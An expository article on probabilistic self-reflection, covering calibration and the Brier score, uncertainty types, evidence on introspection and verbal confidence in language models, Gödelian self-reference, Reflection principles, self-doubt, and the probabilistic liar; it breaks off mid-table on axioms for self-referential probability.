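# Probabilistic self-reflection: how far a learning system can represent its own uncertainty

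## Beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and calibration

A system engages in probabilistic self-reflection when it holds beliefs in degrees and also holds beliefs about those degrees. The system can be a person, an idealised reasoner in a theorem, or a neural network. Philosophers came to the subject by studying self-doubt, and logicians by asking how much a formal language can express about itself. Forecasters had a more practical reason, since people who act on a stated probability want to know whether to believe it. Machine-learning researchers now share that reason because language models will give a percentage for almost any answer on request.

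Suppose a diagnostic program examines a chest X-ray and assigns a 70% probability to pneumonia. The doctor asks what probability the program assigns and how far she should trust it. The first question is about the program's own state, so the correct answer is 70% whether or not the patient is ill. Answering the second requires comparing the program's earlier probabilities with the patients' actual diagnoses. If only half of the earlier patients given a 70% probability had pneumonia, the doctor should treat the figure as about 50%, even though 70% is still the correct answer to the first question.

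The notation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* keeps the two questions apart. Write q for the claim, P for the program's own probabilities, PR for objective probability, and a vertical bar for "supposing that". The program's state might then be:

- P(q) = 0.7
- P(P(q) = 0.7) = 0.99
- P(PR(q | P(q) = 0.7) = 0.5) ≥ 0.5

The program assigns a probability of 70% to the claim, close to 100% to the statement that it does so, and at least 50% to the hypothesis that half the claims it assigns 70% turn out to be true. These three assignments can all be consistent with the laws of probability.

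### Credence and coherence

A credence is a system's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability: none is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

The usual argument for coherence is based on betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If its credences set the prices it will accept, the agent pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back. The argument depends on the link between belief and betting, but someone who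 hates gambling may be very confident of a claim and still refuse to bet on it.

Coherence is also a weak requirement. A system could assign pneumonia a probability of 0.99 in every healthy patient and 0.01 in every patient who has it, and still be coherent.

Whether machines have credences is open to dispute. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe three ways researchers try to measure credences in language models, the neural networks that generate text by predicting the next word or word fragment. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer comes back, or read off the probability the model assigns to the word "True" after a statement. Keeling and Street think it plausible that such models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and note that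 the three techniques might fail to measure credences even if they exist. The theorems about self-reference do not depend on settling this dispute, because they treat a credence function as a rule that assigns numbers to sentences.

### Having uncertainty, representing it, reporting it

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times with slight variations. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* treats the share of runs that predict an event as the event's probability, so if 34% of the runs give at least 2 mm of rain in twelve hours, the probability of that much rain is 34%. The machine-learned system that ECMWF put into operation in July 2025 produces 51 such forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). Each run computes one future for the atmosphere, and nothing in it represents the share of other runs that agree with it. The ensemble therefore has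 an uncertain output distribution but no self-knowledge. People or separate software count the runs afterwards. They may also correct the count, since ECMWF notes that an event no run predicts may still have a probability of 1 or 2%.

A system represents its uncertainty when it has an internal state that varies with that uncertainty and that later processing can use. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found such a state in Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. It appears just after the model's answer, before the model could detect a request for a confidence rating. When the researchers raised or lowered it, the model's stated confidence changed too.

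A model may represent more about its confidence than it reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict both the confidence it stated in words and the confidence implied by its output probabilities. The internal activity explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in the confidence implied by the probabilities, including a good deal in each that the other measure did not explain. The paper concludes that both measures are lossy readouts of a richer internal representation. This kind of probe shows that the information can be read from the model's activity, but not that the model itself uses it.

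A system can also report a confidence without representing its own uncertainty. A program that prints "70%" after every answer does this. A subtler example, which Keeling and Street take from the machine-learning literature, is a model that imitates a well-calibrated person. If it has learned from its training text that people are sure about capital cities and hesitant about medieval harvests, it could produce sensible percentages without using any information about what it knows itself.

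A report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes caused it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires little more than this causal connection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires more: the description must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, the state must influence it inside the model rather than through the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must register the state before describing it. Lindsey motivates the last condition with a thought experiment in which someone stimulates the part of a network that drives it to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The network begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the final word. The report is true and the state caused it, but nothing in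 the network registered the state until the word came out. Lindsey concedes that the paper's experiments test this condition only indirectly.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a similar standard but also requires privileged access, which means the report must draw on something inside the model that the input alone does not supply. If an outsider with the X-ray and a record of the program's past behaviour could predict its stated 70% just as well, the statement is not evidence that the program has introspected.

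### Chance and ignorance

Two systems each give 0.5 to heads on the next toss of a coin. The first has been told that its coin is fair. The second has been told that its coin has two identical faces, but not whether they are heads or tails. The first system's uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from chance in the outcome being predicted. The second system's is epistemic, because it comes from the system's lack of information about the coin. After observing one toss, the second system can predict every later toss with certainty, while the first should still give 0.5 to heads.

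Machine-learning researchers often measure the split with entropy, which is 0 for a certainty and 1 bit for an even yes-or-no question. The total is the entropy of the prediction. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the system knew the true state of the coin, and the epistemic part is the difference:

epistemic = H[p(z)] − E[H[p(z | θ)]]

Here z is the outcome, θ is whatever the system is unsure about in the outcome's source, H is entropy, and E is an average over θ. The formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the two-faced coin.

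Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in real cases. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use the two terms for more ideas than two terms can cover. In particular, people take the formula to measure how much uncertainty further data would remove, but with limited data it only estimates that amount, sometimes badly. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can shrink the supposedly irreducible part, as a camera that recorded the fair coin's speed and spin might. The contrast between the coins still holds despite these criticisms. Both systems hold 0.5, so a system that stores only that number cannot distinguish the two cases.

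### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so claims given a probability of 80% come true 80% of the time. It is a property of a series of forecasts, so one patient's outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Suppose the diagnostic program has now seen 100 patients, of whom 40 had pneumonia.

| Stated probability | Patients | With pneumonia | Observed frequency | Gap |
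|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the forecasts:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.10

For comparison, Kumaran and colleagues report 0.12 for Gemma 3 27B and call the model reasonably well calibrated. The measure depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If all 100 patients are put in a single row, the average stated probability is 46% and the observed rate is 40%, so the error is only 0.06. It is this small because the program's slight underestimates at low probabilities offset its overconfidence at high ones.

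A worse problem is that a program could ignore the X-rays, give every patient the base rate of 40%, and have a calibration error of exactly zero. Its predictions would be useless to the doctor because they would not distinguish one patient from another.

A measure from weather forecasting deals with this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in the form now common for yes-or-no claims, is the average of (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if not. Lower is better. The diagnostic program scores 0.21 and the base-rate program 0.24, so the overconfident program wins. The arithmetic splits the 0.21 into parts:

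0.21 = 0.24 − 0.047 + 0.017

The program's score is the base-rate score minus 0.047 for sorting patients into groups that really differ, plus a penalty of 0.017 for miscalibration. If its makers replaced each stated probability with the observed frequency in its row, the penalty would disappear and the score on these patients would fall to 0.193.

Brier's own example has the same shape. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, where a constant forecast of 0.3, the true frequency of rain over those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42. (His version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

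The score also removes the temptation to shade a forecast. A system with credence p that states f should expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The last term is zero only when f equals p. At a credence of 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and rounding up to 1 raises it to 0.30. This assumes that stating the forecast does not change the outcome.

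### Sentences about themselves

A system with beliefs about its own credences needs a language that can express claims about those credences. If that language also includes a modest amount of arithmetic, it contains sentences that refer to themselves, even if it was not designed to.

The reason is a coding trick. Give every formula of the language its own number, and write ⌜A⌝ for the number of A. Claims about formulas then become claims about numbers. Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The diagonal lemma states that for any property A which the language can express, there is a sentence D such that F proves

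D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the construction in full. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into formula number x yields a sentence with property A", and let k be the number of B. Let D be the sentence produced by putting k into B. D is true exactly when putting k into formula number k yields a sentence with property A. Since formula number k is B, putting k into it yields D itself.

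Logicians often explain this by having D "say of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* advises caution, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

Alfred Tarski's theorem is one application. Suppose the language had a formula Tr for truth, so that F proved, for every sentence A,

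Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

Applying the lemma to "not Tr" gives a sentence L that is equivalent to its own untruth. By the truth formula, L is also equivalent to its own truth, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, no consistent system of this strength can define truth for its own language, although a richer language can define it from outside. Replacing "is not true" with "has probability below one half" in the same construction gives the probabilistic liar.

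Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns proof instead of truth. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence expressing that F has no proof of 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then

F ⊬ Con(F)

that is, F has no proof of Con(F). The argument takes a sentence G that is equivalent to its own unprovability in F. A proof of G would bring with it a proof that G is provable, and hence a proof of not-G, so if F is consistent it has no proof of G. F is strong enough to carry out that piece of reasoning itself, which means that it proves "if Con(F), then G". A proof of Con(F) would therefore deliver a proof of G, and there is none.

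A system that reasons only by the rules of F thus cannot prove that those rules never lead to contradiction, but a system with other rules may be able to. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, using an induction principle that those axioms cannot prove. A reasoner confined to Peano arithmetic could follow his proof up to the step that needs this principle.

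## What a second-order probability adds, and when to trust one's own probabilities

Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti, who built much of the modern theory of subjective probability, both distrusted probabilities of probabilities. Savage argued that a forecaster who uses a second-order probability to express doubt about a first may doubt the second too and need a third, with no obvious place to stop. He also thought the extra level would not change how she should bet. Suppose she thinks the probability of rain is either 0.2 or 0.8 and finds the two equally likely. The laws of probability average them to 0.5, so she should bet on rain exactly as if she had simply assigned it a probability of 0.5. De Finetti made the more fundamental objection that a probability expresses someone's uncertainty about an event, and so is not itself a fact that she could be uncertain about.

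### Two coins

Savage's averaging argument is right about a single event, but it doesn't cover learning from evidence. Suppose you have one coin that you know to be fair and another whose bias, the chance of heads on each toss, you don't know. You consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. As with the fair and the two-faced coin in the previous section, you should give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss of either coin. But you can learn only from tosses of the unknown coin, where each head is evidence of a bias towards heads.

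If θ is the bias, the probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ over all the values from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). After n heads in n tosses, your credence in another head should therefore be

[1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

| | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

A defender of Savage could answer that first-order credences already contain all this, provided there are enough of them. Before any toss, your credence that the first two tosses will both land heads is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one. Your credences in every possible sequence determine how you should respond to any run of tosses. De Finetti proved that if your credences in sequences of any length don't depend on the order of the heads and tails, they are equivalent to an average over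 coins with fixed biases. So the second-order distribution is a compact way to store how your credence would change with evidence.

The regress is harmless for a similar reason. Suppose you are also unsure whether all biases are equally likely or whether the mint favours values near 1/2. You can average the two distributions into one that gives the same predictions for this coin after any number of tosses. A third level becomes useful only if there is something further to learn about, such as other coins from the same mint. Savage's argument still works against using second-order probabilities to represent imprecise credences, because averaging removes the imprecision. Roush (2016) points out in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that this was the use Savage was attacking.

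### Uncertainty about one's own credence

The unknown bias is a fact about a coin, and you can be unsure of it while being certain that your credence in heads is 1/2. Uncertainty about your credence is harder to make sense of. De Finetti's objection is most plausible here, because it seems you could find out what you think by asking yourself.

Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, separates this uncertainty from doubt about whether one's credence is the rational one. In her example, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. People cannot feel the drug working. Jane still knows that her credence is 0.5, but she doubts whether her evidence supports it.

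Roush explains how someone could be unsure of their own credence by following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who treated a credence as a disposition to act. People are often wrong about how they would act. In hiring experiments, people who would sincerely deny any racial bias have preferred some CVs to others that differed only in the racial associations of the name. On Ramsey's view, these people have a belief that they think they lack.

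Brian Skyrms, who defended second-order probabilities in 1980, proposed a way to measure them. Ask someone to bet on how she will bet on a claim, and then have her bet on the claim itself. She might place the later bet dishonestly in order to win the earlier one, so the experimenter makes the stakes on the claim much larger. Skyrms also needed a rule to connect the two levels. With P for the higher-level credences and p for the lower-level ones, it is

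P(q | p(q) = x) = x

With this rule, second-order probabilities can represent some kinds of learning that first-order ones cannot easily represent. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight might raise your credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7 without making you certain of any statement about the cloth. Skyrms could treat you as learning a second-order fact from the glimpse, that your credence is now 0.7. Updating on that fact by the rule produces exactly this shift.

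In the 1980s, Haim Gaifman built a general theory of higher-order probability on the same rule. He took p to be an expert's probability, and he defined an expert for you as any source whose probabilities you would adopt if you knew them. That could be a weather office or yourself tomorrow. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, notes that this definition makes "trust the experts" automatically true. The definition leaves open whether a particular source, including your later self, is an expert for you.

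### Trusting one's later self

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that a rational person must always treat her later self as an expert. With P₀ for present credences and P₁ for later ones, van Fraassen's Reflection is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Averaging over all the values that r might take gives the expectation form:

P₀(A) = E₀[P₁(A)]

Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you now think each one is.

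The expectation form follows from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a person who learns E moves her credence in A to P(A | E), the credence she previously had in A on the supposition of E. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, use numbers that fit a patient waiting for a test result. She gives 0.5 to a positive result. A positive result would put her credence that she is ill at 0.6, and a negative one would put it at 0.2. The laws of probability fix her credence today:

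0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

If her credence today were 0.5, she would expect the test to reassure her on average, so she should already be less worried. Evidence may move a credence a long way, but a person who updates this way cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. The same idea appears later in the self-trust theorems for logical inductors and in tests of whether a neural network's successive predictions average out correctly.

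The calculation assumes that the patient knows the possible results, that exactly one will occur, and that she will read it correctly and update on it. Briggs (2009) proved in *Distorted Reflection* that van Fraassen's Reflection holds for anyone who meets conditions of this kind and also knows her own present credences. In the well-known counterexamples, someone expects not to meet these conditions.

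One counterexample to Reflection involves memory loss. You are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that you will later forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Your later credence that you ate it tonight will therefore be 0.1, so by Reflection your credence should be 0.1 now, even while you are eating it. Another counterexample involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take it, by Reflection you should already be 99% confident that you can fly.

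Briggs handles these cases with a correction. Let D be the amount by which you expect a later credence of r to exceed what true evidence would support. Then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

For LSQ, D is 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so learning that you will be confident does not change that credence. In a milder case, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely of whatever he reports. If he doesn't know, he will guess, with a 50% chance of being right. His report therefore has a 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 chance of being correct. Your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should then be 0.95, so D is 0.05. Briggs's formula always holds because it follows from the laws of probability alone, but its usefulness depends on how well you can estimate D.

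Spohn adds that if a person who has already forgotten something discovers her earlier credence, perhaps from a diary, she should adopt it, because her earlier self was better informed. Each person has to judge for herself whether her earlier or her present state is better. Someone who has had a religious vision and someone who has drunk too much may both be sure that they now see more clearly.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

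Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument, and the counterexamples do not show where that argument goes wrong. Zollman and Dorst give a simple version of the argument. A woman has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. She knows all this in advance, so her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5.

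A bookmaker can exploit the difference. Today he pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. If her price tomorrow is a dollar, he does nothing, and she pays him the dollar. If her price is still 50 cents, he sells her two such tickets at that price, which are worthless because the coin must have landed tails. She loses 50 cents either way.

Briggs replies that a guaranteed loss can reveal either of two defects, incoherence or self-doubt. An incoherent person accepts bets that lose money in every possible situation, like the agent in the previous section who paid $105 for a certain $100. A self-doubting person accepts bets that lose money in every situation where she has the credences that led her to accept them, but that would make money in some situations where her credences were different. Briggs illustrates the difference by comparing believing both a claim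 and its negation with believing that you believe both. The contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, but the belief about yourself can be, and you may have good evidence for it, although holding it means that you are wrong about something.

By this test, a person is incoherent if she breaks the rule of Bayesian updating, whereas violating Reflection only means she suspects that she will break it. If someone is about to give her LSQ, that suspicion is correct and she should have it. The betting argument therefore supports a rule for changing one's credences but gives no reason to trust a later self whom one expects to break that rule.

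### The unmarked clock

The problems so far have involved drugs and forgetting. Timothy Williamson devised an example that involves neither and in which only a single moment matters. Adam Elga used it in 2013 to argue against the idea that one's credence should match whatever credence one takes to be rational.

A clock has a single hand and no marks on its face. You glance at it and can tell the hand's position only to within one minute. The hand is at 20, so you should give 1/3 each to 19, 20 and 21, and hence 2/3 to the claim that it is at 19 or 21. You also know how the right response depends on where the hand is:

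| Hand's position | Positions left open | Rational credence in "19 or 21" | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 | No |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 | No |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 22 | 21, 22, 23 | 1/3 | No |

The rational credence is 2/3 only when the hand is at 20, and then the claim is false. So if you suppose that the rational credence is 2/3, you should give the claim credence 0. The expectation form also fails. You give each of the three middle rows probability 1/3, so the rational credence you expect is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 4/9, but the rational credence for you is actually 2/3.

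If you could inspect your own credences and knew that they were the right response to the glance, you would notice that they left open exactly 19, 20 and 21, and infer that the hand was at 20. So the example works only if you are unsure either what your credences are or whether they are right.

Complete trust in your present credences always requires certainty about what those credences are, which is the introspection principle. Let C be the claim that your credences are exactly the ones you in fact have. On the supposition of C, C is certain. If you trust your own credences on every subject, then on that supposition you should also give C whatever credence you actually give it. So you must already give C a credence of 1. Zollman and Dorst point out that writers on the subject sometimes overlook this result.

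Elga's diagnosis was that the ideal credences may themselves include doubt about whether they are ideal. On the supposition that a certain set of credences is ideal, you have a piece of information that those credences lack. He therefore proposed giving them the information before deferring to them:

P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q | P′ is ideal)

In the clock example, suppose that the credences suited to position 20 are ideal. The hand must then be at 20, so you give probability 0 to "19 or 21". Conditioning those credences on their being ideal also gives 0, so the two sides agree.

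Kevin Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better* (2021), object that this revised principle is too weak, because you can satisfy it while regarding the source as an anti-expert. Imagine a weather office that gives rain a 10% chance on days when it will rain and a 90% chance on days when it will stay dry. The office knows this pattern but is unsure of its own figure for today. Supposing that the figure is 10%, you and the office would both be certain of rain. Elga's condition therefore holds, but nobody should let the office decide for them whether to carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a different objection, that the revised principle still has to treat some things as beyond doubt, such as the rule for updating on evidence, although Elga revised the original because even an ideal agent may doubt whether it is ideal.

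Dorst and colleagues base their own account of trust on decisions. You value a source if, for every decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting it choose using its probabilities as by choosing now using yours. The woman with the fair coin values her later credences, even though they violate Reflection. If the coin lands tails, she will choose as she would have today, and if it lands heads, she will choose with full knowledge. For a person who is always certain of her own credences, valuing her later ones is equivalent to obeying Reflection.

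The clock example fails even this weaker test. Suppose someone who has not seen the clock can bet at even odds that the hand is at 19 or 21, and she lets you decide after your glance. You will accept only if your credence that the hand is at 19 or 21 is above 1/2. That happens only when the hand is at 20, so she loses every bet you accept and would do better to refuse. If three equal thirds is the right response to the glance, then rational credences are not always worth deferring to in decisions, and looking at a clock can make a rational person's decisions worse.

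### Being wrong about one's own beliefs

The clock example leaves open how far a rational agent can be mistaken about its credences, not just unsure of them. Many philosophers have thought betting arguments rule out both. Suppose your credence in q is 0.7, but you are only 60% sure that it is 0.7. You should be willing to sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if your credence in q is 0.7. Because your credence is in fact 0.7, you lose 40 cents whether or not q is true. Soshichi Uchii argued on these grounds in 1973 that coherence requires certain and accurate knowledge of one's own credences.

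Roush thinks that this argument would prove far too much, because it would also make ordinary ignorance irrational. If a coin has already landed heads under a cup where you can't see it, you would sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents. You would be sure to lose 50 cents, but only in the sense that the result is already fixed. Your credence of 0.7 is also a fact that could have been different, and for all you know it is different. A test of rationality therefore has to include the situations in which your credence is different and you win the bet.

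A subtler argument starts from Reflection applied to a single moment, which philosophers also call Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

If you satisfy Self-Respect and are certain that your credence is x, then your credence must be x. So if coherence required Self-Respect, it would rule out being certain but wrong about your own credences. Suppose you violate Self-Respect by giving q a probability of 0.7 on the supposition that your credence in q is 0.5. A bookmaker can then sell you a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if q is true, with a refund if your credence is not 0.5. If your credence is 0.5, he can buy the ticket back for 50 cents, and you lose 20 cents. By adding a small side bet on whether your credence is 0.5, he can spread that loss so that you lose money whether it is or not.

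Roush answers with an alternative rule:

P(q | P(q) = x) = P(q)

An agent that follows it treats the mere fact that it has a certain credence as irrelevant to whether q is true. Its conditional credence therefore equals its credence, whether that is 0.5 or 0.7, and it never has two prices for one ticket, even if it is wrong about which price it has. This defence depends on letting the conditional price vary with the agent's credence across situations. A critic who holds the agent's actual conditional price fixed, as the usual betting test does, will find two prices again. The disagreement is about which situations a fair test should compare, which arithmetic cannot settle.

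Roush also argues that uncertainty about one's beliefs can be useful. In her example, an employer who is certain she is unbiased takes no precautions, while one who is unsure removes the names from job applications. With illustrative payoffs, the certain employer gains 4 if she is unbiased and loses 3 if she is biased, while the unsure employer gains 1 if she is unbiased and 3 if she is biased. The unsure employer avoids the loss only because she removes the names, which an employer certain of her fairness could also do.

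Zollman and Dorst identify a limit on how long this kind of ignorance can last. Suppose the woman whose coin has landed tails does not know her own credence in heads and is about to offer a price of 50 cents. If she knows that her prices reliably match her credences, she can make the same inference as the bookmaker, conclude that the coin landed tails, and drop her credence to 0. Either she learns her credence by acting on it, or she ignores this information and loses money. A bookmaker who had to fix all his bets in advance could not exploit her, and Zollman and Dorst leave open whether that is the fairer test.

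She can stay ignorant of her own credences if the link between them and her actions is noisy. Some cognitive scientists suggest that people judge by drawing a few samples from an underlying credence, as if tossing a biased coin several times. A person with a credence of 0.4 would then sometimes accept an even bet, and neither she nor an observer could infer the 0.4 from that one choice. So whether a rational agent can stay ignorant of its own credences depends partly on how those credences lead to actions.

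Being unsure of one's credences does not by itself show how to correct them. For that one needs evidence about how reliable they are. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, considers an eyewitness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Her rule for such cases, with PR for objective probability, is

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

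If witnesses who are 95% confident are right 70% of the time, the witness should lower her confidence to 70%. The doctor in the previous section adjusted her program's forecasts in the same way. The rule follows from the widely held principle that one's credence should match what one believes the objective probability to be, and it can also raise a credence that was too low. Finding that frequency, z, is hard because the witness must decide which people, and which conditions of stress, light and distance, resemble her own case closely enough.

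### Modest believing

In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) defends a principle called Modest Believing, which holds that a rational person's confidence reflects the evidence that her thinking may go wrong. The principle is itself a controversial philosophical claim, and philosophers have a poor record of judging such claims correctly, so if it is true, nobody should be very confident of it.

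Elga suggested in 2010 that such a principle should exempt itself. Christensen finds this hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest, since the thinking behind the principle is as fallible as that behind any other philosophical view. He prefers to accept the awkward result, which he illustrates with a student called Modini. She is 95% confident of one answer to a famous puzzle in decision theory. When she learns that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her, she lowers her confidence to 75%. She then meets older students who hold that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. Modini has good reason to think these students know more philosophy than she does, so she comes to believe that they are probably right. She now regards her 75% confidence as irrational, and Christensen asks whether she may keep it.

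The usual defence of keeping the 75% credence is that Modini expects it to be more accurate than 95%, whether or not it is rational. This is true by the Brier score, where her credence of 0.75 gives an expected penalty of about 0.19 for 0.75 and 0.23 for 0.95. But if she measures error by the plain distance between a credence and the truth, the expected errors are 0.375 and 0.275, so the overconfident answer has the lower expected error. A student modest enough to defer to her seniors about rationality might also defer to them about how to measure accuracy, and she would then lose this defence.

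Christensen concludes that she never needed it. Suppose that people short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get only one calculation in six right. Someone who learns that she is short of oxygen should give her answer a credence of about 1/6, even if she has never thought about what makes a belief rational. She should revise because she has evidence that her answer is wrong. In most cases, evidence that a belief is irrational is also evidence that it is wrong, so it is usually a mistake to keep a belief that one considers irrational. This connection fails under the older students' theory, because the fact that Modini took her fallibility into account is not evidence that her answer is wrong.

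Many philosophers still hold that it is never rational to keep a belief that one considers irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that supports them. A pilot who may be short of oxygen stays confident that she has enough fuel, while doubting that her evidence supports this. She would have to think that she had reached the truth by luck. Christensen can agree that the pilot is irrational, because her doubt comes from evidence of error and Modini's does not. He also accepts that his defence can help only someone who is mistaken about rationality, since if Modini were right to call her credence irrational, she would be irrational to hold it.

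## Sentences about their own probability: why perfect self-knowledge leads to contradiction

A coherent system can satisfy the introspection principle, and so be certain of its own credences, as long as it thinks only about coins, clocks and its own credences in claims about them. Once its language contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, it no longer can. Let P be the system's own credence function. By the lemma, there is a sentence π for which the system proves

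π ↔ P(π) < 1/2

The probabilistic liar, π, is true if the system's credence in it is below one half, and false otherwise. Unlike "this sentence is not true", it can have an ordinary truth value. If the system gives π a credence of 0.3, then π is true. An outsider who can read the 0.3 may be certain of that, so the problem arises only for the system itself.

### Two cases, one contradiction

The contradiction needs three assumptions.

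- **Coherence.** The system gives the same credence to sentences that it can prove equivalent, and its credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1.
- **Introspection.** If the system's credence in a sentence is below 1/2, it is certain that it is below 1/2. If the credence is at least 1/2, it is certain of that.
- **Existence.** There is a sentence π that the system can prove equivalent to P(π) < 1/2.

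Suppose first that P(π) is below 1/2. By introspection, the system is certain that P(π) < 1/2. That claim is provably equivalent to π, so by coherence the system is also certain of π. Then P(π) = 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is below 1/2.

Now suppose that P(π) is at least 1/2. By introspection, the system is certain that it is, so by coherence it gives the claim P(π) < 1/2 a credence of 0. It must then give π a credence of 0 as well, which contradicts the supposition. Both cases are impossible, so the three assumptions cannot all be true.

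The source of the trouble is easier to see if introspection is left out. Coherence and the equivalence already imply that

P(π) = P(P(π) < 1/2)

so the system's credence in π is also its credence in a claim about its own state. If that credence is 0.3, the system thinks it 70% likely that its credence is at least 1/2, which is wrong. If it is 0.9, the system is 90% sure that its credence is below 1/2, which is also wrong. Whatever number it holds, a coherent system gives the false description of its own credence a probability of at least 1/2.

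Asking for confidence instead of certainty therefore does not help. The philosopher Michael Caie drew attention to this conflict in 2013, in an argument that Bowen (2021) sets out in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*. Caie assumed only that a rational agent is more than 50% confident of the truth about which side of 1/2 her credence is on, but no coherent agent can meet even this condition for π.

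Caie concluded that we should give up coherence rather than introspection. He argued that if we give up introspection, rationality will sometimes require an agent to have poor access to her own credences. Bowen finds giving up coherence just as hard to accept, since a rational agent would then have a credence above 0.5 in a claim and at least 0.5 in its negation.

### Which principles a system can adopt

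*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) examines what a system can assume about its own credences when it reasons, using a deliberately minimal theory called RKf. The theory contains arithmetic for the rational numbers and a probability symbol, Pr, which applies to every sentence of the language, including sentences that contain Pr. Its axioms make Pr obey the laws of probability for finitely many alternatives. Its Necessitation rule lets anyone who has proved a sentence in the theory conclude that the sentence has probability 1.

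RKf does not include the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. The matching principle for truth (if A is true, then A) seems undeniable, but it produces a version of the liar paradox when combined with Necessitation. The principle for probability 1 is easier to doubt, because an agent can be certain of something false. RKf is consistent without it, and Cieśliński and colleagues ask which statements about self-knowledge can be added as axioms.

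| Candidate axiom | In words | Consistent with RKf? |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) = 1 → Pr(Pr(A) = 1) = 1 | Whoever is certain is certain of being certain | No |
| Pr(A) < 1 → Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1 | Whoever is not certain is certain of not being certain | No |
| Pr(Pr(A) < 1) = 1 → Pr(A) < 1 | Whoever is certain of not being certain is not certain | No |
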